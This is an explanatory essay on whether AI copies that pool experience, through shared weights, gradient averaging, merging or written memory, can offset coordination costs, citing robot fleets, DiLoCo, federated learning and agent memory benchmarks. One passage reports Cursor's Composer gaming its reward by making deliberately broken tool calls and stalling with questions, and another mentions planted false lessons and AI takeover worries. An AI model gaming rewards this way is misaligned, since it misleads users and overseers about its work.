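# Pooled experience among AI copies: does learning together offset the costs of coordination?

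## What pooled learning is and which costs it might offset

Pooled learning is any process by which the experience of one running copy of an AI system improves the behaviour of other copies. Fleets of robots and cars already learn this way, and some writers on AI expect large groups of AI workers to do the same. Human organisations spend more effort on communication and supervision as they grow, which helps limit their size and capability. A group of AI copies would also spend effort on coordination, but if every copy learned from all the others, the improvement might make up for that effort.

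*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system in which up to 96 two-armed robots of the same model practise tabletop tasks such as folding clothes and packing phones. In one failure, a robot tries to fold a T-shirt in half, but its right gripper misses the shirt's right corner. A human operator marks the attempt as a failure and resets the table. Software then takes a clip of up to three seconds from just before the end of the attempt and compares it with a shared store of successful attempts by all the robots on the task. It picks the ten stretches that most resemble the clip in camera image and arm position. For the missed corner, it found robots doing the same step properly on shirts of other colours. The training program gives those stretches extra weight when it teaches the robots to imitate past movements, and the servers that steer the robots switch to the updated program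 at regular intervals. After seven or eight hours of this training with 16 robots, successful folds rose from 103 to 118 out of 120 trials. The researchers ran those trials on two robots that had supplied none of the training data.

This example contains most of the subject's vocabulary. An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, here the copy that steers one robot. A *collective* is all the instances that work for one owner or purpose, and n is the number of instances in it. Their *experience* is the record of what they did and what resulted. For the robots, it consists of camera images, joint positions, the movements they made and a label for success or failure. D is the total amount of experience the collective pools. A *policy* is the rule that turns what an instance observes into actions. The robots' policy is a neural network that takes in three camera views, the joint positions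 and an instruction in words, and outputs a short sequence of arm movements.

The network's behavior depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The training program compares the network's output with movements that worked and uses these examples to estimate a *gradient*, the direction in which changing the weights would reduce the error. It then moves the weights a small step in that direction and repeats the process thousands of times. The robots do none of this computation. They send their records to a central store and never have to explain anything to one another.

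### What it costs to work together

Coordination cost is the effort a group spends on communicating, dividing work, resolving conflicts and supervising instead of on the work itself. The best-known account is Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which draws on his experience managing the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that occupied more than a thousand people at its peak. Each new worker has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so training effort grows in proportion to the number of workers. Communication can grow faster. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n workers form n(n−1)/2 pairs, so two workers make one pair and four make six. Past some size, the added communication cancels what the group gains by dividing the work. This is the reasoning behind Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks introduced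 the law as an outrageous oversimplification.

Organisations exist largely to avoid those pairs. If every member except the head reports to one supervisor, the links form a tree with only n−1 links. But messages then have to pass through the levels of the tree, and the number of levels grows with the logarithm of n. If each supervisor has ten reports, one more level makes room for about ten times as many members.

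| Members (n) | Possible pairs, n(n−1)/2 | Links in a tree, n−1 | Levels below the head, ten reports each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 96 | 4,560 | 95 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 499,999,500,000 | 999,999 | 6 |

So the number of links grows with the square of n only when every pair must talk, although people often quote this as the law of coordination. In a tree, the number of links per member stays just under one at any size. But a tree loses information that the full network would carry. Suppose a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each step up the tree. It then has about a 74% chance of getting from the bottom of the million-member tree to the head. Work also often needs links that the tree lacks. Brooks called the tree a "barely passable approximation" to the way people on a project really communicate, and thought this was why committees and task forces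 arise.

A common record that everyone can consult avoids both pairwise channels and a hierarchy, but it adds reading. The OS/360 project kept such a record in a workbook, and Brooks wanted every programmer to see all of it. Within six months the workbook was about five feet thick. Changes came to some 150 pages a day, and filing them took a significant part of everyone's working time until the project moved to microfiche. AI agents face the same tradeoff. The essay *Coasean economics of agent swarms* mentions a case in which 1,200 agents worked through a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages. Those agents could have formed 719,400 pairs, and the board made nearly all of those channels unnecessary. But if each agent had read every message, the total would have been some 84 million readings. This added reading matters for pooled learning because a shared store is one of the main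 ways to pool experience.

The share of working time that a fleet loses to faults also depends on how its control software is designed. In the 96-robot run of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a fault interrupted some part of the fleet every 22 minutes on average. The software restarts only the robot that failed, so if each robot fails at a fixed rate, the lost share stays the same as the fleet grows. If the software restarted every robot after each fault, doubling the fleet would roughly double the lost share, because faults would come twice as often and each would stop the whole fleet.

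### Why copies might share more cheaply than people

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives a reason to expect that AI copies can escape part of the cost of coordination. Engineers design digital computers so that the same program runs identically on different machines. Two copies of a network can therefore hold exactly the same weights, and each weight does the same job in both. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in each copy, and learning from its own data would change it by +0.04 in the first copy and by −0.02 in the second. The average change is +0.01, so both copies move the weight to 0.51, and each learns something from the other's data. When thousands of copies process different data and average the changes to all their weights in this way, every copy benefits from data that only one of them processed.

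People cannot share knowledge by copying connection strengths from one brain to another, because no two brains have the same connections. A learner must instead imitate what a teacher says or does, which Hinton calls slow and painful. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (2025), Hinton said digital copies are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". The abstract does not explain how he arrived at that figure, which is best read as a claim about how much information can pass between copies, not how useful that information is.

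Hinton's evidence is that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. This is good evidence that copies can merge weight changes, since developers train large models by running many copies on different parts of the data. It is much weaker evidence about pooling lessons that instances learn on the job, because the training data is mostly text that people had already written and the merging happens before deployment. Language models do not pool lessons from the job by default. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* explains that whatever a model learns within a conversation vanishes when the conversation ends, unless someone builds a way to store it in the weights or a lasting memory. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the essayist and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever regard the lack of continual learning as a major bottleneck,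 while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been more hopeful.

Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* gives the fullest picture of what pooling would do for an organisation. It describes a company whose workers and managers are all AIs, and calls the central model "mega-Sundar" after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A human chief executive learns about the company from filtered reports, dashboards and a few meetings. Mega-Sundar would instead keep making specialised copies of itself, send them to work, and absorb what they learned from each customer conversation and engineering decision. Patel compares this with Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers, but expects the copies' learning to be combined by something better than averaging, such as written summaries, direct exchange of the networks' internal representations, or precise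 edits to the weights.

Patel infers from this that miscommunication inside the firm would all but disappear, and that firms would grow. The inference rests on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist because some dealings cost less inside a company than on the open market, which implies that firms grow as the cost of internal dealings falls. Patel also sees a limit, because a company that plans everything internally may drift away from what customers want and needs profits and losses to correct it. Patel concedes in a footnote that AI firms may prefer to keep communication in compact symbols, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into insight. If so, even perfect copies would benefit from sharing less information than they could.

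Patel gave the essay a 25% chance of roughly describing how such firms will work, and called the exercise "shooting-the-shit". The essay's scenario also depends on AI that can do basically anything a human can. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), Patel expected such AI within a decade or two, in the form of billions of intelligences that can "copy and merge all their learnings".

### Copying, pooling and the two ways to beat a cost

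Copying differs from merging, and Patel's essay treats them under separate headings. A firm that has one AI engineer as good as Google's best can run a million of them. This requires no new experience, because the firm trains the skill once and spreads the cost over all the copies. The two test robots in the T-shirt trials benefited from copying, since they received a finished policy and had contributed nothing to it. The 16 robots whose attempts improved the policy were pooling their experience. If one instance does an amount q of useful work, n copies do n × q in total, with q fixed. Under pooled learning, q rises with D, and D rises with n. A company's success from running many copies is therefore evidence for pooled learning only if each copy also gets better because the others exist.

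Pooled learning can also help with coordination by reducing its costs or by offsetting them. For example, 100 instances that could each finish ten tasks a day would together finish 800 if they lost a fifth of their time to coordination. If better communication halved the lost time, the cost would fall and the total would rise to 900. The total would also reach 900 if the instances still lost a fifth of their time but pooled lessons made the remaining time 12.5% more productive, which would offset part of the cost. Reduction can recover at most the 200 tasks lost to coordination, whereas offsetting can continue for as long as the instances have something useful left to learn. Patel's end to miscommunication is a reduction, and the robots' better folding is the kind of gain that could offset a cost. Pooling also adds work. In the robot fleet, people still judged every attempt and reset every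 scene, and a single attempt at packing a phone produced a 1.58-gigabyte record.

### The argument in four premises

The case that large collectives of copies can outrun their own coordination costs needs all of the following:

1. Copies can merge their lessons cheaply.
2. The value of the merged lessons grows with the number of copies.
3. That value grows faster than the costs of communication and control.
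4. The advantage survives contact with opponents.

Hinton's argument is almost entirely about how easily copies can merge what they learn, and it is strong on that point, at least for copies that start from the same weights. It does not show that more copies make the lessons more valuable. A thousand robots that miss the same corner of the same shirt produce a thousand records, but the later ones may add little to the first few. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. The folding policy failed twice in its 120 trials, so a larger fleet could hardly improve on it by that measure, though it might learn to fold other garments or do more tasks.

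Whether the gains from pooled learning outgrow the costs of coordination depends on how fast each grows with the number of instances, n, and the table above shows how much the growth in costs can vary. If every pair of instances must coordinate, the burden on each instance rises in proportion to n, and the value of pooled lessons to each instance would have to rise as quickly to keep up. If instances can coordinate through a tree or a central store, the lessons need to improve much less to offset the costs. Neither Hinton nor Patel compares the gains with the costs.

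The last premise extends the argument beyond tasks like folding laundry. Unlike a T-shirt, a competitor, a fraudster or an army can change its behaviour in response to what AI copies have learned. Opponents may make old experience useless by switching tactics, or plant false lessons among the true ones. Copies with identical weights also have the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one is likely to work on the rest. This premise matters most to those who worry about AI taking power from people. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the interviewer asked Hinton how AI might destroy humanity. His answer centred on whether digital intelligence is simply a better form than ours, and he pointed in particular to the ability to make many copies of one network. People facing such a collective would adapt, so how it would fare against them does not depend only on how easily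 its copies can merge what they learn.

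## Sharing what is learned through model weights

How easily copies can merge what they learn depends on what they share and how often. Engineers have four main ways to combine many copies' experience in one set of weights. The copies can send raw records to a central trainer, average their gradients after every training step, average their weights after many steps, or finish training separately and then merge their networks. The less often they synchronise, the further the combined model can drift from the one a single trainer would have produced with all the records.

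### Raw experience and a central trainer

The T-shirt-folding robots pool their experience through a central trainer, which can select, reweight or reuse any record. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to combine robot policies and treated the performance of a policy trained on all the pooled records as the upper limit for the other methods.

The drawback of sharing raw records is the volume of data. Wang and colleagues contrast a fleet that sends terabytes of records a day with one that sends only the weights of its small networks, which take up megabytes a day. For large language models, the weights are much larger than the text of a conversation. A conversation of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) takes up about 40 kilobytes, while a trillion weights at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, as much as 50 million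 such conversations. A collective of large language models can therefore send far less data by pooling raw text instead of weights, unless the text is too private to send.

### Averaging gradients at every step

Instances can also keep their records and send only gradients. Suppose instance k holds Dₖ of the D records and computes the gradient gₖ from them. All n instances start from the same weights w and take the same step:

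w(new) = w − η × Σₖ (Dₖ/D) × gₖ

Here η is the step size, and Σₖ adds up the contributions of all instances. If one instance has 300 records and a gradient of 0.2 for some weight, and another has 100 records and a gradient of −0.2, the weighted average is 0.1. A central trainer with all 400 records would have computed the same number, apart from rounding, because the gradient of an average error is the average of the gradients. Developers train large models this way inside data centres and call it data-parallel training.

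At every training step, the copies must exchange as much data as the model contains. A trillion weights at 16 bits each are 16 trillion bits, which take 40 seconds to cross an otherwise idle 400-gigabit-per-second link in one direction. Models of this size are in everyday use. The coding model Composer 2.5, for example, has 1.04 trillion weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Training takes many thousands of steps, so machines joined by one such link would spend much of their time waiting. Data centres get around this by splitting the model over many machines with many fast links.

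Adding copies barely lengthens those 40 seconds. The average of a thousand gradients has as many numbers in it as a single gradient, and machines can pass partial sums around a ring, so each one sends about the same amount of data however many take part. The copies therefore avoid the pairwise channels that burden human teams. Waiting time does grow with n, because every machine has to wait for the slowest one, and a larger group has more machines that can fail.

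### Averaging weights after many local steps

Phones cannot exchange gradients thousands of times a day, and their keyboards record passwords along with everything else. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, therefore proposed federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only weight changes. In each round of their method, *federated averaging*, a server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones. Each phone takes many training steps on its own data and returns its new weights, wₖ. The server then replaces the shared weights with the average, in which each phone counts in proportion to its data:

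w(new) = Σₖ (Dₖ/D) × wₖ

If every phone takes just one step on all its data, averaging the phones' weights gives the same result as averaging their gradients. With more local steps, training needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication, but the two methods no longer give exactly the same result. After the first step, each phone computes gradients using slightly different weights from the others, and averaging the weights of good networks may not produce a good network.

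McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 examples, and then averaged their weights. If both networks had started from the same random weights, the average made smaller errors on the full data than the better of the two. If they had started from different random weights, it was far worse than either. Copies of one AI system start from the same weights, so the first result applies to them, at least until training makes their weights very different. This happens sooner when their data conflict.

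*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models. Each worker, a group of closely connected chips, trains its own copy for 500 steps. A coordinator then averages the changes and uses the average as a gradient for one large step, with momentum, so part of the previous step's direction carries over. The table shows the results for a model with 150 million weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last three rows used the same amount of data and computation.

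| Training method | Perplexity | Time | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 16.23 | 1× | none |
| Eight workers, gradients averaged every step | 15.30 | 1× | every step |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 15.02 | 1× | every 500 steps |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 14.72 | 8× | none |

DiLoCo performed better than gradient averaging with 500 times less communication, but worse than a single worker that trained on the same amount of data in sequence. Its eight parallel workers achieved about 80% of the single worker's improvement. A collective of copies also gathers experience in parallel, so it likewise learns less from the same amount of data, but it takes much less time.

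When copies exchanged what they had learned every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9%. This small loss comes from drift. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that copies diverge further when they train alone for longer, and their average change then matches the direction of closely synchronised training less accurately. In a replication, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) found that extra workers did not speed up the early phase of training. Eight workers were well behind gradient averaging after 44,000 steps, though they matched it after 88,000.

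Later versions cut the traffic and the waiting further. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), workers send the model in fragments, at four bits per value, and keep training while the fragments travel. In a simulation of models with up to 100 billion weights, this method needed links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while gradient averaging needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated long-distance fibre links and found that a very small network needed about five bits per value when trained to completion, while one bit was enough for a language model early in its training. At five bits per value, the trillion-weight transfer would take 12.5 seconds. It is still unknown how many bits a language model needs late in training.

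*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) tries to reduce the time workers spend waiting for one another. A central synchroniser merges updates from whichever workers are available, giving more weight to those that have processed more data, and stalled workers catch up later. The team simulated training in which each chip fails about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, conventional training did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for the decoupled version with eight workers. With 2.4 million chips, the figures fell to 40% and 80%. In models with up to nine billion weights, decoupled training produced about the same scores on standard tests as conventional training. The decoupled design recovered much of the time lost to coordination, but the remaining loss still grew with the number of chips.

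In the largest test outside a company's own data centres, volunteers and paid contributors trained a 72-billion-weight language model over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). In each round, every participant trained for 30 steps, sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, and added the rest to the next round's changes. Each change sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6% against 84.3%.

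These experiments show that infrequent merging works, but they tested few copies. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), the internet run merged at most 20 at a time. The original DiLoCo experiments used up to 64, but perplexity was no better with 64 than with 16. The internet run also lost part of the advantage of averaging, because every participant downloaded every selected contribution, so the amount each one downloads grows with the number of contributors.

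### Merging networks that trained apart

The digit networks with different starting points failed to merge because their neurons were in different orders. If two neurons in the same middle layer trade places and keep all their connections, the network computes exactly what it did before. A layer of only ten neurons can be arranged in more than 3.6 million equivalent ways, and separate training runs end up with different ones.

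Averaging the weights of two networks can erase what they compute, even when the networks behave identically. Suppose network A has two middle neurons that pass on positive inputs and block negative ones. The first neuron has an input weight and an output weight of +1, and the second has −1 for both. An input of 3 activates only the first neuron and comes out as 3, while an input of −3 activates only the second and comes out as −3. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so it gives the same outputs. But averaging the two networks position by position pairs every +1 with a −1, so all four weights become zero and the merged network outputs 0 for any input.

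Wang and colleagues designed FLEET-MERGE to find matching orders before averaging. It proceeds as follows:

1. Average all the policies into a rough reference policy.
2. Take one robot's policy, blend it with the reference in random proportions, and measure how well the blend imitates the demonstrations stored on that robot.
3. Shift the order of the policy's neurons in the direction that reduces the blend's error. Because a gradient cannot adjust an all-or-nothing swap, the program uses a "soft" order, in which a neuron can sit 70% in one position and 30% in another.
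4. Round the soft order to a true one, do the same for other robots' policies, and recompute the reference.

After enough repetitions, the reference becomes the merged policy. The robots' networks also feed their state at one moment into the next, so each reordering must apply to those connections too. The robots never share their demonstrations.

The main test used Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The merged policy performed well on nearly all of them, although the robots never pooled their data. Training merged the policies repeatedly and restarted every robot from the merged policy each time, so it is closer to federated averaging than to merging 50 finished experts once. Joint training on pooled data remained the upper limit for this repeated merging. When policies from five data sources were merged only once, FLEET-MERGE beat plain averaging.

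The problem of matching neurons hardly arises among copies of a single system, since their neurons start out in the same order. It matters when collectives with separately trained models combine what they have learned. If the models also differ in design, reordering neurons will not make their weights correspond, so the collectives have to exchange something other than weights.

### Bits sent and knowledge gained

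To put rough numbers on Hinton's comparison with speech, suppose a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits. Sending a trillion 16-bit weights then moves 160 billion times as much data. But the receiving copy already has most of those bits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, studied language models in reinforcement learning, where a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. About 99% of the 16-bit weights did not change from one training step to the next.

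In the 16-bit format that Miahi and Belilovsky studied, rounding usually erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. A weight of 0.01 would need to move by about 0.00004, but a typical step was about 0.000003. The trainer keeps a more precise copy, where these steps add up until they are large enough to change the 16-bit value. By sending only the weights whose 16-bit values had changed, Miahi and Belilovsky cut a 14-gigabyte transfer to 140 megabytes, and the receiving machines rebuilt exactly the same model. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar hundredfold saving. This matters because in one earlier training run over ordinary connections, each transfer of a 62-gigabyte model took 14 minutes on average. The number of bits sent is also a poor measure of what the copies learned, since one hundredth of the bits produced the same model.

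The experience itself sets a firmer limit because, as McMahan and colleagues point out, an update can never contain more information than the data behind it. A user who rejects a suggestion provides at most one bit, even if the resulting update changes a trillion weights. A faster link cannot raise that limit. A short sentence can also be very useful to a listener who has the background to understand it. For example, "The supplier changed its part numbers in March" takes a few hundred bits and could prevent thousands of errors. Weights do have an advantage for skills that are hard to put into words, such as the timing of a gripper, but the size of that advantage depends on the skill and has little to do with the ratio of 160 billion.

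### Exchanging attempts instead of weights

In *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025), eight copies of a small language model, each with its own half a billion weights, shared attempts at problems as plain text. The problems covered nine kinds of task, including arithmetic, logic and calendar puzzles, and a program could check every answer. In each of 2,000 rounds, a copy trained on eight sets of attempts, each containing eight answers to one question. The researchers varied how many sets the copy produced itself and how many it took from the others.

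| Own sets / borrowed sets | Total reward | Gain over no sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | 561.79 | none |
| 6 / 2 | 854.43 | 52% |
| 4 / 4 | 1,093.31 | 94% |
| 2 / 6 | 945.87 | 68% |

An even mix worked best. The copies that borrowed the most kept learning quickly and then forgetting. Amico and colleagues suggest that stronger copies picked up bad answers from weaker ones, and that the common pool got worse because each copy contributed so little to it. The answer format that the checking program expected spread among the copies almost at once, though they got no separate reward for using it.

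The even mix also needed only half as many fresh attempts as no sharing, 32 sets a round across the group instead of 64. But the comparison favoured sharing in one respect. In this kind of training, a copy learns by comparing eight answers to the same question, so it learns nothing from a set that is all right or all wrong. The sharing copies removed such sets from the pool before borrowing, while the copies that worked alone trained on everything they produced. Some of the 94% gain may therefore come from better selection, which a single copy could achieve by making more attempts and discarding the useless sets.

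A public trial with thousands of participants had no such filter, and its results were mixed. The same model with 0.5 billion weights did significantly better in the group than alone after about 175 rounds, but a newer and stronger model with 0.6 billion weights did about equally well either way. The researchers, who work for Gensyn, the company that runs the trial's platform, think better filtering would help stronger models too. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) compared sharing whole attempts, estimates of how good each attempt was, and successful outcomes between models of different families during training. Sharing successes struck the best balance, which also suggests that choosing what to share matters more than sharing everything.

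### How often deployed models learn from use

The clearest cases of language-model products that update their weights from daily use come from Cursor, the company behind a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and making no suggestion scores 0. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted therefore scores p − 0.25 on average, so the model learns to make no suggestion when p is below 25%.

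This kind of training needs records from the version being trained, and each update makes those records slightly out of date. Cursor therefore has to release a new version to users before the next training step, and one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted its suggestions 28% more often. If each request returns at most one yes or no, a day's answers total at most 50 megabytes, not counting the code around them.

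Cursor later did the same with Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from use, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the result for regressions. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with live users, the model's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These are modest gains for so much experience. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and needs large batches, a limit on parallel experience that can be described mathematically.

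Shared weights also spread bad habits to every user at once. Cursor at first threw out records in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Engineers caught both problems and changed the rewards.

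Cursor's copies send records of use to a central trainer, as the folding robots do, and receive a finished update rather than averaging their weights with one another. Cursor's engineers wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained on fixed data or the work of paid labellers, and released new models every few months. Papers from late 2026 still describe frozen weights as the norm, including *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026).

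Fan and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and to graded answers. The model reasoned about its failures and, without using gradients, found an edit that made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 new problems. This resembles the precise edits that Patel imagined AI firms using to combine what their copies learn. But each new edit replaced the one before, so the experiment didn't test whether edits from two copies could work together in the same network.

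## Sharing what is learned through an external memory

Storing lessons as text avoids the problem that two edits to the same weights can undo each other. A *shared memory* is a store of written lessons or records that many instances can search while their weights stay fixed. Several companies already offer one for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks in several steps. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that many agents can share, each with its own access rights. GitHub (2026) lets the parts of its coding assistant, Copilot, share what they learn about a codebase, so a lesson from writing code can help in reviewing it.

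### How a lesson reaches another instance

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested a memory system called Spark with simulated bank customers. All three work for The Memory Company, which sells Spark, so they had a commercial interest in the result. A lesson passes through the system in four steps:

1. An instance finishes a conversation and learns whether it handled the request correctly. It cannot write to the memory before then, so a confident mistake in mid-conversation does not reach other instances.
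2. The instance writes one rule about what to do in a certain situation. A rule might be "When a customer reports a card stolen abroad, freeze it before ordering a new one." The instance adds a title and the question that a later instance would probably ask when it needed the rule.
3. Software rejects malicious or worthless entries. If the rule repeats one already in the store, the software adds it to the old entry as further evidence. Other programs delete entries that have lost their value, settle conflicts and draw general rules from groups of similar entries.
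4. Another instance searches the memory for its own customer's request and reads the best matches. Their order depends on relevance and on how useful earlier readers found them.

Search reduces how much the instances have to read. If each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had searched it once and read five messages, they would have done 6,000 readings in total instead of about 84 million. But an instance that reads so little depends on the search to find the right entries, and finding them gets harder as the store grows.

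### What the memory added in a bank

The test used the banking tasks of τ-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents. A second language model played the customer, and an attempt succeeded if it left the bank's database in exactly the right state. In every condition, the agent could search about 700 policy documents for the bank's rules. The agent attempted each of the 97 tasks four times, trying every task once before repeating any. Each attempt was a new conversation, so only the memory carried information from one attempt to the next.

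The memory began empty, and the agent received one of two kinds of feedback. The weaker kind was only a verdict of right or wrong. The stronger kind also included the full sequence of correct actions after each failure. In the last two rows of the table, each model read the finished memory that the other had built from these corrections.

| Model and memory | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 |
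|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts only | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Mistral Large, Sonnet's store | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral's store | 31.4% | 46 |

Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often with verdicts as without memory, and 2.6 times as often with corrections. Corrections helped it solve 22 of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, while verdicts alone helped it solve 5. Tablan and colleagues argue that the memory did more than store answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and a different model could use the rules. But a correction contains the solution to the task, so the test mainly shows that the memory could provide a solution when the same task came up again. Even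 this often failed, since 62 of the 84 tasks stayed unsolved although the agent received the correct actions after every failure.

The first attempts matter most for pooled learning. When the last tasks first came up, the memory already held lessons from almost all the others. Yet with corrections Mistral Large solved only 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 6 without memory, a difference that chance could explain. Lessons from one task gave no measurable help with other tasks. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. In work like this, an instance benefits from the others only if one of them has already faced the same situation.

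When that condition holds, the lessons work across models. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's store than with its own, and Sonnet gained from the rules of a model that succeeded only a quarter as often. In both directions, the reader solved about 31% of the tasks that the writer had solved but the reader had never solved alone. *EpiCon* (2026) reports smaller gains over a wider range of work. Across eleven benchmarks, a finished store of shared experience raised the average score by 3.2 points when a different model used it, and by 4.2 points when a different agent system did.

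### Whether other users' lessons add to one's own

The banking test compared having a memory with having none, so it cannot show how much an instance that already keeps its own lessons gains from those of other instances. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured that gain in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, using a system called ShareMem. Each user had a separate agent with its own memory, and ShareMem added a shared pool of lessons. Agents read at most five lessons per task, with or without access to the pool.

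Mind2Web is a benchmark of recorded tasks on real websites, in which an agent must choose the right page element and action at each step. Across four models, an agent's own memory raised the share of correct steps by 6.2 to 8.5 percentage points, and the common pool added another 2.35 to 4.10. The pool also added 1.25 to 2.46 points to average success on VitaBench 2.0, which covers deliveries, shops and travel. On the programming benchmark MemoryCode, it added 0.16 to 2.91 points.

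The web result comes from a setup that favours sharing. For each website, one user had all the past experience and another had all the test tasks, so no agent had worked on the site it was tested on. Hu and colleagues then divided the same experience more evenly. When agents had their own experience of the site for about half of their tasks, the gain from sharing fell from 4.10 points to 1.30, and when they had it for 99%, the gain disappeared (−0.13). A large collective therefore gains most from a shared store when its work is so varied that each instance keeps meeting situations new to it but familiar to others.

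The quality of the lessons mattered as much as their coverage. When Hu and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations behind the web lessons with the agents' own attempts, which contained mistakes, success fell by 5.90 points with the common pool and by 1.53 points without it. The difference of about 4.4 points is as large as the whole gain from sharing. On VitaBench, sharing still helped even though the agents learned only from their own work, but there the system accepted lessons only from fully successful attempts.

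Sharing more could also do harm. Programmers in a company may all benefit from the same method for organising code but differ in how they like to name things. Hu and colleagues tested a version that also gave agents other users' preferences, labelled as such. On both benchmarks that involve preferences, its average score was lower than ShareMem's with all four models. Some agents followed another user's preferences despite the labels and explicit instructions not to. ShareMem avoids this by leaving individual preferences out of shared lessons. A lesson might instead include an instruction to check the user's naming style, which the agent then looks up in that user's own memory.

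### Memory compared with weights

A collective can store the same experience in a shared memory or in the weights of every copy. The table lists the main differences. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also describes many of them.

| | Written memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of update | Immediate, once the store accepts an entry | Needs training and a new release, which took Cursor 1.5 to 5 hours |
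| Capacity | The store can keep growing, but only a few entries fit into each task | The size of the model sets a limit, and new training can erase old skills |
| Cost per use | A search and extra text to process on every task | Little or none after training |
| Tacit skill | Only what words, pictures or recorded examples can convey | Can include skills that nobody can describe |
| Portability | Any model that can read the entries | Copies of the same model |
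| Inspection and reversal | People can read, correct or delete a single entry | People can restore an older version, but can hardly find or remove one lesson |

Several experiments in 2026 put the same experience into both the model's weights and written notes, and compared the results. In *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) had three models with seven or eight billion weights practise on simulated phone apps. They sorted the records by type of information, then either gave each type to the model as notes or trained the model on it. Training on the positions of buttons and search fields raised success by 6.7 percentage points, compared with only 1.8 when the model was given them as notes. Sequences of steps helped more as notes, raising success by 5.2 points compared with 1.0 from training.

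Information worked better in the weights if it recurred in many unrelated tasks, and better in notes if its value depended on what was on the screen at that moment. Averaged over the three models, the success rate was 19.2% without experience, 28.0% with everything in the weights, 28.5% with everything in notes, and 33.2% when each kind of information was stored according to these two properties.

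Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, found a larger advantage for notes in a task where a simulated robot arm had to reach a cube. A language model looked at the scene and chose where to move the arm. Before choosing, it could read lessons from its own similar attempts, each with a picture of the scene. Tu trained copies of the model on the moves it made with this memory, to test whether training could build the benefit into the weights. Copies whose training included the gist of the lessons reached the cube in 26 of 100 trials, and copies trained on the moves alone reached it in 25. But when one of the trained copies could read the lessons during the task, it reached the cube 49 times, up from 15. The original model, without extra training, reached it 48 times with the same lessons.

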